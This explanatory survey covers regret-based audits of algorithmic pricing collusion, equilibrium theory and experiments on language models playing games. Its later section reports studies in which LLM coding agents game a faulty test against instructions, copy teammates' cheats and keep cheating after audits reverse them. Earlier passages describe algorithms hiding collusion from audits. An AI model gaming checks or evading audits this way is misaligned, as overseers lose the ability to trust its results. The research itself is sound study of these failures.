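Diagrams, empirical games and learned equilibria all require a model of the market or a runnable copy of it. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs neither. A regulator uses the log a seller's pricing algorithm kept while in use to test whether the algorithm responded well to the market it faced. They count a seller whose algorithm did so as competitive, because a colluding seller holds its price above the one that would earn it the most, given what the others charge.

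They prefer logs to source code or test results. A regulator can learn little about how a neural network will behave from its source code, and publishing the code could expose trade secrets. Running the algorithm on test inputs covers only a tiny fraction of the situations it will meet, and a seller could hide collusion from the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

### High prices without an agreement

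*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) prompted much of this work. In the study, pairs of Q-learning sellers that could see only the last round's prices reached high prices without communicating. Their strategies took between about 400,000 and several million rounds to settle, depending on how much the sellers experimented. The sellers then earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from full collusion. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut for a single round, its rival also cut prices, and both then returned to their earlier prices. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting.

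Economists call collusion genuine if punishment sustains it and spurious if the algorithms have failed to find a profitable way to undercut (*Learning to Charge More*, 2025). In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested which kind the Q-learning sellers showed. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, stopped the learning, and found the same high prices and the same reaction to undercutting. But in 960 pairs, when one seller was forced to raise its price, the rival also cut its own. In 914 pairs, the sellers would return to the same pattern of prices from any starting point, so their return after an undercut is weak evidence of punishment.

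Undercutting for one round lost money in 92% of pairs. But the best deviation against the rival's fixed strategy would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. On this evidence, prices stayed high because the algorithms had never tried the strategies that would have earned more. Calvano and colleagues had found that both sellers played best responses in about half of their runs. The two studies trained their algorithms differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

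A regulator who had to prove punishment would have to settle this dispute for every market. Hartline and colleagues (2024) avoid the dispute by checking a seller's log for prices higher than would have been best against the prices its rival actually set. The log will contain such prices whether the seller fears retaliation or has learned badly.

### Two kinds of regret

Regret depends on which alternative rules the auditor compares with the seller's record. Suppose a seller can charge one of three prices, X, Y or Z, and its log covers ten rounds.

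| | Seller's choice | X would earn | Y would earn | Z would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–5 | X | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Rounds 6–10 | Z | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The seller earned 30. *Best-in-hindsight regret*, also called external regret, compares this with what the best single price would have earned. Charging Y in every round would have earned 25, and charging X or Z would have earned 15, so the seller has no regret of this kind. *Calibrated regret*, also called swap regret, compares the 30 with what the seller would have earned under the best replacement rule, which either keeps a price or replaces it with the same other price every time it was used. Replacing X with Y and keeping Z would have earned 35, so the seller's calibrated regret is 5, or 0.5 a round.

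The seller evidently had information that distinguished the first five rounds from the last five, since it changed its price. Calibrated regret shows that it did not fully use this information. Best-in-hindsight regret does not detect this, because the seller's good choices in the last five rounds outweigh its poor ones in the first five.

Hartline and colleagues (2024) show how this could hide collusion. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. This earns seller 1 about 0.1780 a round, more than the 0.1773 it would earn from the best single price, about 0.52, so it has no best-in-hindsight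 regret. But charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66 would earn it about 0.013 more, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

Besides the problem of private information, the weaker measure can fail to detect high prices. Many standard learning algorithms favour whichever price would have earned most over the whole record, so early rounds still influence them after the market has changed. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) constructed a market in which one seller exploits this to lead such an algorithm into high prices. Both sellers profit, and best-in-hindsight regret shrinks towards zero for both.

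This does not mean these algorithms usually collude. In simulations of a million rounds, *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) found that two of them settled on competitive prices. The same paper proves that low best-in-hindsight regret is also compatible with arbitrarily high prices, so a regulator could not rely on it as a test.

Keeping calibrated regret low gives a stronger guarantee. If every seller does this, their combined play ends up close to a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, which means low prices in the two-price game.

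#### Regret and deviation gain

A long record of high/high in the two-price game gives each seller a calibrated regret of 1 a round, because pricing low would have earned 4 instead of 3 against the rival's recorded price. Both sellers fail the audit, even though neither could gain by undercutting if both are patient and follow the retaliating rule. The regret calculation leaves out retaliation because it holds the rival's recorded prices fixed.

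An auditor can therefore conclude from low regret that a seller competed in each round, but high regret does not prove that the seller could have earned more in the repeated game. Hartline and colleagues (2024) accept this consequence and regard high prices sustained by the prospect of retaliation as collusive, even when every seller is acting in its own interest.

### Running the audit

For each round, the log must contain the probability the algorithm assigned to each price, the price it drew, and the quantity sold. The regulator doesn't need the rivals' prices. The main difficulty is that the log shows sales only at the price the seller charged, while regret also depends on what the seller would have sold at the other prices.

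Random price changes solve this. Suppose a seller charges 0.60 with probability 0.1, and 30% of customers would buy at that price. When the seller charges 0.60, the auditor divides the share of customers who buy by the probability of that price and records 0.3/0.1 = 3. In all other rounds, the auditor records 0 for that price. The average over many rounds is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, the correct figure. This works even if demand keeps changing, because the seller picks the rounds that test the price at random. Statisticians call this a *propensity score* estimate.

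The auditor then takes four steps:

1. For each price the seller used, estimate what it would have gained by charging each alternative whenever it charged that price.
2. Keep the best alternative for each price and add up the gains.
3. Repeat this for every plausible cost, and keep the cost that makes the seller's regret lowest.
4. Add a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regret the regulator is willing to tolerate.

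The original version requires the seller to charge every price with some probability in every round. An algorithm that does not can meet the requirement by drawing a random price in a small share of rounds, though it gives up some profit. The 2025 version drops the requirement and instead assumes the worst the data allow about untried prices. Since raising a price should never increase sales, sales at an untried price can be at most those at the next lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried nothing lower, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

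Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.1 always charges 0.50 and sells to 40% of customers, earning 0.16 a round. The auditor assumes that a price of 0.45 would have sold to everyone and earned 0.35, so the seller fails the audit. A colluding seller therefore can't pass by never testing a lower price. A competitive seller that never experiments would also fail, because the seller must supply the evidence. Hartline and colleagues (2025) prove that any audit that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret must be at least this strict.

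A pass applies only to the rounds in the log. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one passes if it happens to run the competitive one.

#### How much data is enough

Let k be the number of possible prices, P the highest of them, π the smallest probability with which the algorithm uses a price, and α the accepted chance of error. The number of rounds that suffices is

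T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

With ten prices up to 1, r = 0.05, π = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this is about 6.8 billion rounds. A seller that set 1,000 prices a second would need 78 days, and one that changed its price every 15 minutes would need more than 190,000 years. If the seller used rare prices a tenth as often, the number of rounds would be about 100 times larger.

The formula covers the worst case, and the estimates may become accurate much sooner. But the margin of error in the fourth step comes from the same calculation, so even a seller with an estimated regret of zero needs at least a quarter of this data to pass. Hartline and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the audit suits online markets with very frequent sales, and list reducing the data requirement as an open problem. Without a tighter margin, a regulator could not use the formal test in most markets.

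### Passing with a higher cost

The regulator usually doesn't know a seller's true cost, so it gives the seller the benefit of the doubt in the audit. A high price that looks collusive for a seller with low costs may be competitive for one with high costs. Hartline and colleagues (2025) tested whether an algorithm could benefit from this leniency by accident, without anyone lying about costs.

The simulation used the same market, with seller costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and a simple form of Q-learning with no memory of past prices. In 100 runs of a million rounds, the sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, well above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, Seller 1 would fail the audit if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator considered 0.3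 plausible.

Against a rival charging 0.65, a seller that charges a lower price p makes a sale with probability 0.939 − p. If its cost is c, its profit is (p − c)(0.939 − p), which is highest at p = (0.939 + c)/2. The most profitable price is therefore 0.52 for a cost of 0.1 and 0.59 for a cost of 0.25. The collusive price of 0.60 is almost exactly what an honest seller with a cost of 0.25 would charge.

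This comparison used the estimates without a margin of error. The formula's margin would have been above 100 after a million rounds, in a market where no price exceeds 1, so no seller could have passed the full test. Even unlimited data would not remove the weakness, because it comes from not knowing the cost. The researchers suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, and that companies supplying pricing software log the costs their customers enter.

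### Collusion without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. They show that prices can be far above the competitive level even when one seller has almost no calibrated regret and the other never reacts to anything.

In the basic model, two sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1, and the cheaper one serves every customer. Competition should push prices close to 0. One seller, the *learner*, uses an algorithm that guarantees low calibrated regret. The other, the *optimiser*, draws its price from the same distribution in every round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, so it cannot threaten the learner.

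Suppose the optimiser picks a price at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge 1/2 and earns 1/4. The optimiser wins when its own price is below 1/2, and earns 1/8 on average. Customers pay 3/8 on average, although neither seller has made a threat and the learner is charging the price that earns it the most against the optimiser's random prices.

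The optimiser can do better by choosing its distribution carefully. Suppose its price exceeds p with probability 1/(ep) for every p between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1, and equals 1 in 37% of rounds. Any price in that range earns the learner p × 1/(ep) = 1/e on average. If the optimiser charges 1 slightly more often, the learner prefers a price just below 1. The learner then wins the 37% of rounds in which the optimiser charges 1, and the optimiser wins the rest at lower prices. Each earns about 0.37 per round, and customers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same average when they computed the optimiser's best distribution for up to 200 price levels.

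The two algorithms are in an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller can gain much by switching to a different algorithm. The learner is already responding well to a fixed distribution, and if the optimiser started undercutting, the learner would follow its prices down.

#### Which seller fails

The learner passes the audit because its regret is close to zero by design. The optimiser fails, with a regret of about 0.63 a round. Its rival's recorded price is just below 1, so charging slightly less in every round would have earned it almost 1 a round instead of 0.37. It would fail even a test of best-in-hindsight regret, since it could have earned this by charging one fixed price throughout. The optimiser that picks prices at random also fails, with a regret of 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8.

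Hartline and colleagues (2025) reply that they aim to exclude collusive outcomes, whatever causes them, and that high prices cannot last if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret. This is correct, but it depends on auditing both sellers. An auditor who examined only the learner would find nothing wrong, although the learner earns as much from the high prices as the optimiser does.

The audit would also fail a seller that charges too much out of ignorance. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, concedes that nobody can tell such a seller from one that keeps its price high to lead others to raise theirs. Hartline calls both non-competitive and leaves open whether either is colluding. The 2025 paper defends failing such sellers on the grounds that good algorithms are readily available and a seller has no sound business reason to use a bad one. That argument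 is more convincing as a reason for a rule covering large online sellers than as grounds for accusing a particular firm of collusion.

### Coordination that individual logs do not show

Auditing every seller separately may still not be enough. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3 when they bid independently, but only 1/2 when they always bid the same amount. The person selling the item loses a quarter of the revenue when the bids match, yet each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases.

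Calibrated regret detects some missed profit here. But honest bidders whose bids vary for no good reason also have some regret, and in the paper's simulations, coordinating that variation never increased regret. A threshold lenient enough to pass noisy, honest bidders would therefore also pass coordinated bidders. Xu and colleagues have not proved that this holds in general.

Agents built on the same model might coordinate in this way without any contact. In one experiment, 20 language models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, each under three different prompts. Bids from two copies of the same model had a small but real correlation (0.053, compared with 0.0001 for different models) after controlling for information that an auditor could also see.

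Comparing the two bidders' logs would reveal strong coordination, but honest bidders can be correlated too. In 24 days of real auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, pairs of apparently honest bidders were often so correlated that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above a threshold, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.81.

### Pricing algorithms and antitrust law

A seller that fails the audit has not necessarily broken the law. In the United States, courts applying the Sherman Act of 1890, the main statute against price fixing, now generally require evidence of an express agreement. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to, is not in itself unlawful. One practical reason for this caution is that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react.

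Under a *per se rule*, American courts treat a business practice such as price fixing as illegal whatever its effects. Under the *rule of reason*, they examine the purpose of the practice and its effects in its market. Hartline and colleagues (2025) propose the audit as a per se rule, so failing it would itself be a violation. Deciding which costs are plausible would fall under the rule of reason.

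The best-known case fits the older idea of an agreement. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement that would restrict RealPage's use of landlords' non-public data. San Francisco adopted a per se rule in 2024, which Hartline and colleagues (2025) describe as an outright ban on automated rent-setting. They object that the rule also bars software that would make the market more competitive.

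California and New York enacted laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. A US Senate bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, went to the Judiciary Committee in January 2025. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that these measures wrongly aim to suppress all implicit exchange of information between algorithms.

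Their argument rests on a theorem, which a simplified example illustrates. Suppose a rival behaves one way for 50 rounds and another way for the next 50. Action 1 earns 1/2 a round in the first half and −1 in the second, action 2 earns −1 and then 1, and action 3 always earns 0. No fixed action earns more than 0 over the 100 rounds. An algorithm that keeps its calibrated regret low whatever the rival does must use action 1 throughout the first half, earning 25. It can then use action 1 for at most 25 more rounds, because beyond that it would have earned more by always using action 3 in place of action 1. It must use action 2 for the rest, so it earns at least 25 in total.

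The algorithm earns more than any fixed action because its choices reflect what the rival is doing. In that sense it has acquired valuable information without communicating. The theorem shows that the same happens in some games between two learning algorithms, if the second one adjusts gradually. A law against acquiring any such information would therefore also forbid the learning that can lead to competitive prices.

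The result is about specially constructed games and does not show that a ban would raise prices in any actual market. It also gives no reason to allow the conduct alleged against RealPage, since an algorithm can learn from its own sales without seeing its competitors' private data. Hartline and colleagues (2026) call for closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and pooled data, along with statistical tests of each algorithm's records and legal protection for algorithms that pass.

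### Agents whose payoffs nobody records

The audit works for sellers because profit is simply price minus cost, multiplied by sales. The log records everything except the cost, which is a single number. An auditor of other agents may not know what they are trying to achieve.

Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos developed a method in 2015 for inferring one missing number from behaviour, and Hartline explains how it works for bidders in repeated auctions. Suppose a bidder wins 60% of auctions and pays an average of 0.30 per auction, counting losses as zero. A higher bid would have won 80% and cost 0.46, and a lower bid would have won 40% and cost 0.18. If winning is worth v, the bidder's average payoff is 0.6v − 0.30. If its regret is at most r, neither alternative can beat this by more than r, which gives

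0.6 − 5r ≤ v ≤ 0.8 + 5r

A bidder with no regret must value winning at 0.6 to 0.8, and a bidder with a regret of 0.02 must value it at 0.5 to 0.9. With more alternatives, the bidder may have some regret at every possible value. The smallest regret that fits the data then shows how far the bidder is from optimal play, even under the most favourable assumption about its value.

This method needs a limited set of possible payoffs. If the auditor doesn't limit the payoffs, every agent passes, because an agent indifferent between all outcomes never has regret. For an agent that negotiates contracts or shares out work, the auditor would have to assume an objective, such as the one its owner has stated. The audit would then show how well the agent served that objective, but not whether it was pursuing some other goal.

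Free text causes a further problem because calibrated regret compares repeated uses of the same action, and a negotiating agent may never send the same message twice. An auditor could group messages into types, such as accepting an offer or demanding a better one, but the result would depend on the grouping. Messages also have no equivalent of the rule that higher prices never increase sales, so the auditor would have little basis for estimating what an untried message would have achieved.

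The audit therefore applies best to language-model agents that choose from a short list of prices or bids and have a measurable payoff, such as the GPT-5 mini sellers that Luo and colleagues tested. Someone would still have to record the probability of each choice, or estimate it from how often the agent makes that choice while its behaviour is changing slowly.

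## The case against equilibrium as a forecast of AI behaviour

A seller's log covers only the past, but a regulator deciding whether to let AI agents run a market also needs to know what they will do. Economists usually predict this by looking for a Nash equilibrium. Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and their co-authors have argued for years that an equilibrium is a poor forecast, because agents that pursue their payoffs may never reach one. Experiments with language models also raise doubts about whether these agents pursue their payoffs at all.

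### Agents may not find an equilibrium

If finding an equilibrium is as hard as most computer scientists believe, agents may fail to find one. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) quotes Kamal Jain's maxim, "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." The maxim applies directly to AI agents because they are computer programs.

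Hardness results cast doubt on how soon agents would reach an equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) accept in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that hardness alone does not refute the common defence that agents will get there eventually. Each step of the rule agents follow can be easy to compute even if the rule leads to a point that is extremely hard to compute, because getting there may take an enormous number of steps. In a real market, costs, customers and software would probably change long before agents reached equilibrium.

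Games whose equilibria are hard to compute may be rare, since the hardness proofs rely on specially built ones. In the two-price game, for example, any competent agent can see that pricing low is best. Agents might also get close to an equilibrium without reaching it exactly, though even an approximate equilibrium with a small fixed ε appears to take more than polynomial time to find in the worst case.

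### Theory does not say which equilibrium

Even if agents reach an equilibrium, an auditor has to know which one. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, study a game in which this is a serious problem. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player can add 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the total reaches 120, they all keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

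Suppose p is 0.9. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 4. This is an equilibrium, because one player cannot fill the pool alone and would lose money by trying. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to give 20 and keep 20, since a player who gave less would leave the pool short and expect to keep at most 4. An unequal split works too, such as three players giving 30 and the other three giving 10. Any way of reaching exactly 120 is an equilibrium if nobody gives more than 36.

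An auditor who knows all the payoffs in this game therefore can't predict whether the group will avoid the catastrophe or who will pay to avoid it. The repeated two-price game has the same problem, since patient sellers can sustain either low or high prices. Milionis and colleagues add that selecting one equilibrium raises further computationally hard problems.

### Learning may never settle

Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors and take turns switching to the best response to the other's last move. If Alice plays rock, Bob switches to paper, Alice switches to scissors, Bob switches to rock, and so on for ever. Each player uses every move a third of the time, as in equilibrium, but anyone who noticed the pattern could beat either player every time.

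A better learning rule might avoid such cycles, and economists have looked for one since before Nash's proof. Milionis and colleagues proved that no rule in a very broad class converges to an equilibrium in every game. They considered rules that determine the next profile from the current one, without jumps or randomness, and that leave the profile unchanged at any equilibrium. They count a rule as converging if some quantity keeps falling until play reaches an equilibrium.

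The proof uses a two-player game with three strategies each, whose equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all strategy profiles is a solid shape with no holes. If a rule carried every profile to the loop, it would continuously shrink that shape into a thin band around the loop. But the band has a hole through the middle, which continuous shrinking cannot create, so no such rule exists.

Some rules consistent with the theorem lead to an equilibrium of this game from every starting point. Under these rules no quantity keeps falling as play proceeds, so tiny errors could repeatedly carry play away from the equilibrium. The theorem does not cover random rules. Players who keep jumping to random profiles will eventually land near an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long.

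The loop of equilibria also depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no games have. For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that does converge. It moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium and slows down near any other. But whoever designs the rule must already know an equilibrium, so the hardness of computing one is still a problem.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, examined three families of convergent rules for these ordinary games. They proved that computing the steps of any of them quickly would have consequences that complexity theorists consider very unlikely. For one family, it would make every problem in PPAD easy. They conjecture that the same is true of every convergent rule. This is still open, and they showed that the usual style of proof probably cannot settle it.

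Accepting approximate equilibria does not fully avoid the impossibility theorem. Milionis and colleagues extended it to approximate equilibria for some fixed ε, and to a set of games that does not depend on exact ties. But this version assumes that players keep their strategies unchanged at every approximate equilibrium, and real agents might keep changing theirs if they could still gain a little.

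#### How often play fails to settle

An impossibility theorem can be proved with a single game in which play fails to reach equilibrium, so it doesn't show how common such games are. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2023) tests this by drawing payoffs at random and having players take turns switching to their best responses. With two players and 100 actions each, play reaches an equilibrium in about 18% of games.

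With more players, whether play settles depends on the order in which they move. If they move in a fixed rotation, the share of games in which play settles falls towards zero as the games get larger. A fixed rotation can trap players in a cycle that a random order would eventually break. If the next player to move is chosen at random, play nearly always settles when the game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, as about 63% of large games do. A proof covers games with two actions per player, and simulations suggest that the same holds with more actions.

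Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied players who gradually favour actions that would have earned more in the past. Players who forget quickly tend to settle, while those with long memories often cycle or behave chaotically unless their interests are well aligned. As the number of players grows, the range of conditions under which play reliably settles on a single profile shrinks towards zero. In one chaotic three-player game, the probability of an action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

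Real payoffs are not random, and many markets have a structure that makes learning easier. Play in a potential game always settles if players take turns improving their payoffs, but it may not if everyone reacts at once. Suppose two identical roads each have a delay of x⁴, where x is the share of drivers using the road. If the drivers split evenly, everyone has a delay of 1/16. If they all take whichever road was emptier the day before, they move together from one road to the other each day, and everyone has a delay of 1.

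Piliouras and colleagues proved that common learning rules can produce swings that cause this much delay. When delay grows as the pth power of traffic, the average delay can be 2ᵖ times the lowest possible average. Drivers who adjust in small enough steps do settle, but they hardly respond to delays.

Piliouras and colleagues show that learners can keep their calibrated regret about as low as possible while their behaviour remains chaotic. A market could therefore pass an audit of its records even though its prices never settle. An auditor who looked only at average behaviour could also miss harm. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025), the average behaviour of a large and varied population converges over time, but chaotic changes along the way leave every agent worse off.

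Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, proposed forecasting the long-run behaviour of a learning rule, including any cycles. Biggar and colleagues would start from the range of possible initial profiles and calculate how likely each long-run pattern is. This could solve the selection problem, but the analyst has to know how the agents learn. Under the rule they suggest, an action becomes more common when it earns more than average. An LLM agent whose weights stay fixed adapts only through its prompt and its record of earlier play, and may follow no such rule.

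### Equilibrium as a test of stability

Equilibrium is also useful for audits, and these objections largely don't affect that use. An auditor can check whether any agent would gain by deviating from a strategy profile that the agents are already playing or that a firm proposes. The auditor doesn't need to find an equilibrium, choose between several, or know how the agents learn. Smithline et al. and Luo et al. could apply this test to language models because they had measured the payoffs.

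Huynh and colleagues likewise use equilibrium in their game as a benchmark for behaviour. If six agents each give 20 when p is 0.9, no agent can gain by giving less. If they do the same when p is 0.1, any one of them could raise its expected payoff from 20 to 36 by giving nothing. The auditor can report that the second arrangement is unstable without predicting what will replace it.

An unstable arrangement can last for a long time if the agents don't act on their incentives. We need experiments to find out whether language models act on theirs.

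### How language models play games

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. In the two-agent version, the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent. An agent that bids x while the other bids y gets a share x/(x + y) and pays x. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they each earn 0.9, but either could earn about 1.21 by bidding 0.35 if the other still bid 0.1.

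When prompted to maximise only their current-round payoff, agents converged on the Nash bids. In a ten-round version, they cut their bids, approaching the best joint outcome over three successive trials. Equilibrium was a poor forecast here, because reasoning back from the final round would have led them to bid 0.5 throughout.

However, the prompt for the ten-round version explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, and recommended bidding low as a signal, matching a cooperative opponent and punishing one that took advantage. The result is therefore good evidence that Gemini could follow cooperative advice, but weak evidence that it would cooperate without any. In this game and a second one, where firms choose how much to produce, agents simply told to maximise their total payoff changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves. With more than two agents,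 cooperation was also incomplete when they could see only the group's total bid.

#### Agreement on competition, disagreement on cooperation

A much larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The models behaved similarly to one another in games of competition and coordination. Their coordination scores had a standard deviation of only 6% of the mean, and in several competitive games they came close to the theoretical benchmark.

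Equilibrium predicts no cooperation in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end. When models played this game, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, so the forecast was almost exactly right for one and badly wrong for the other.

The models differ further in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, much like the seller in the ten-round pricing game that copies its rival and then sets a low price at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, when nobody could punish it for defecting.

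These habits changed a lot between versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the fall between the OpenAI models may reflect model size, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Either way, an auditor cannot assume that an upgraded agent will behave like the one it replaces.

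#### Contributions that ignore the stakes

Huynh and colleagues tested whether models respond when the incentive itself changes. They ran the shared-pool game 3,950 times with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When copies of one model played together, four of the five gave about 20 units each at every positive level of risk, including levels at which everyone would have done better by giving nothing.

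Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. Without risk, contributing loses money whatever the other players do, so an agent can see that it is better not to contribute without solving a hard problem, choosing between equilibria or learning over many rounds. The critics' theoretical arguments cannot explain this result, because they are about agents that pursue their payoffs.

The original prompt twice hinted at an equal split and told players that the group "must" reach the target. Replacing this wording with neutral phrases made little difference. Telling each agent that only its own cash mattered reduced contributions at zero risk for most models, but only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. When asked separately which of two strategies would earn more, several models answered correctly at different levels of risk but kept contributing about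 the same amount.

Models can also respond to changes that leave a game's equilibria the same, such as multiplying every payoff by ten. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their usual size, with 40 games in each setting. Cooperation varied with the size of the payoffs and with whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese.

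### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the games above, agents know what each outcome is worth. Agents that work together on software usually don't, and have to infer what their overseers will reward. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this affects cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

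Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and submissions were not labelled as passing or failing. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem no agent copied the cheat, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

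#### Imitation or incentive?

An automated check marks each submission separately, so an agent's result does not depend on whether its teammates cheat. If every agent already knew how the check worked and how to beat it, game theory would predict that an agent behaves the same way alone as in a team. A teammate's cheating can therefore change an agent's behaviour only by giving it useful information or by leading it to imitate.

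Vaid's experiments change one thing at a time, which helps to separate these explanations. Each percentage below comes from between 60 and 168 agents.

| What changed | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learn that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with no cheat to copy | 6% | 44% |
| An accepted cheat gains a note that an audit reversed its acceptance | 96% | 68% |
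| Agents see six honest teammates fail, with no cheat to copy | 0% | 14% |
| A lone agent sees a working cheat with no author | 7% | 20% |
| An honest teammate warns against an unlabelled cheat | 64% | 21% |

The first and third rows support an explanation based on incentives. These agents had nothing to imitate, but they had learned that cheating would pass or that honest work would fail. In the first comparison, the extra sentence may not explain the whole difference, because the agents that received it worked alone and the others worked in teams.

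Such incentives cannot easily explain why 68% of agents still cheated after reading that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. Perhaps these agents adopted the only working method they had seen. Their training may also have rewarded passing tests so consistently that the reviewer's decision mattered less.

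Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. An experimenter could separate them further by varying how much an accepted submission is worth while showing every agent the same cheat. The result would affect what overseers should change, because better tests would remove an incentive to cheat, but agents that imitate might stop only if someone removed the cheat from the shared record. Vaid has not yet tested removing the cheat from the record.

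Evidence from less controlled settings is also mixed. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter, Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open problems and shared every successful submission with the group. One agent found a way to cheat the evaluation, and the method spread. DeepMind's researchers wrote that some agents that were reluctant at first adopted it "in response to competitive pressure". But as more agents cheated, the others faced stronger competition and also saw more examples, so it is hard to tell whether they were responding to competition or imitating other agents.

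In one case, agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that they would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted agents inclined to cheat as well as influencing others. Such self-selection cannot explain Vaid's main results, because there the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

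Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

### What a behavioural model can replace

If equilibrium forecasts badly, an auditor can instead fit a model to what agents actually do. Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, did this for 22 language models, using 30 trials of each of 13 games. Their method assumes that players reason to different depths. A player of depth 0 chooses at random, and a deeper player responds to a mixture of shallower ones. Choices are noisy, but better-paying actions are more likely. The probability that a player of depth k chooses an action is proportional to

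exp(γ × k × expected payoff)

where γ measures how consistently players choose what pays. In the two-price game, pricing low always earns 1 more than pricing high. With γ = 1, a player of depth 1 therefore prices low 73% of the time, and a player of depth 2 does so 88% of the time. The researchers find the average depth and the value of γ that best fit each model's choices.

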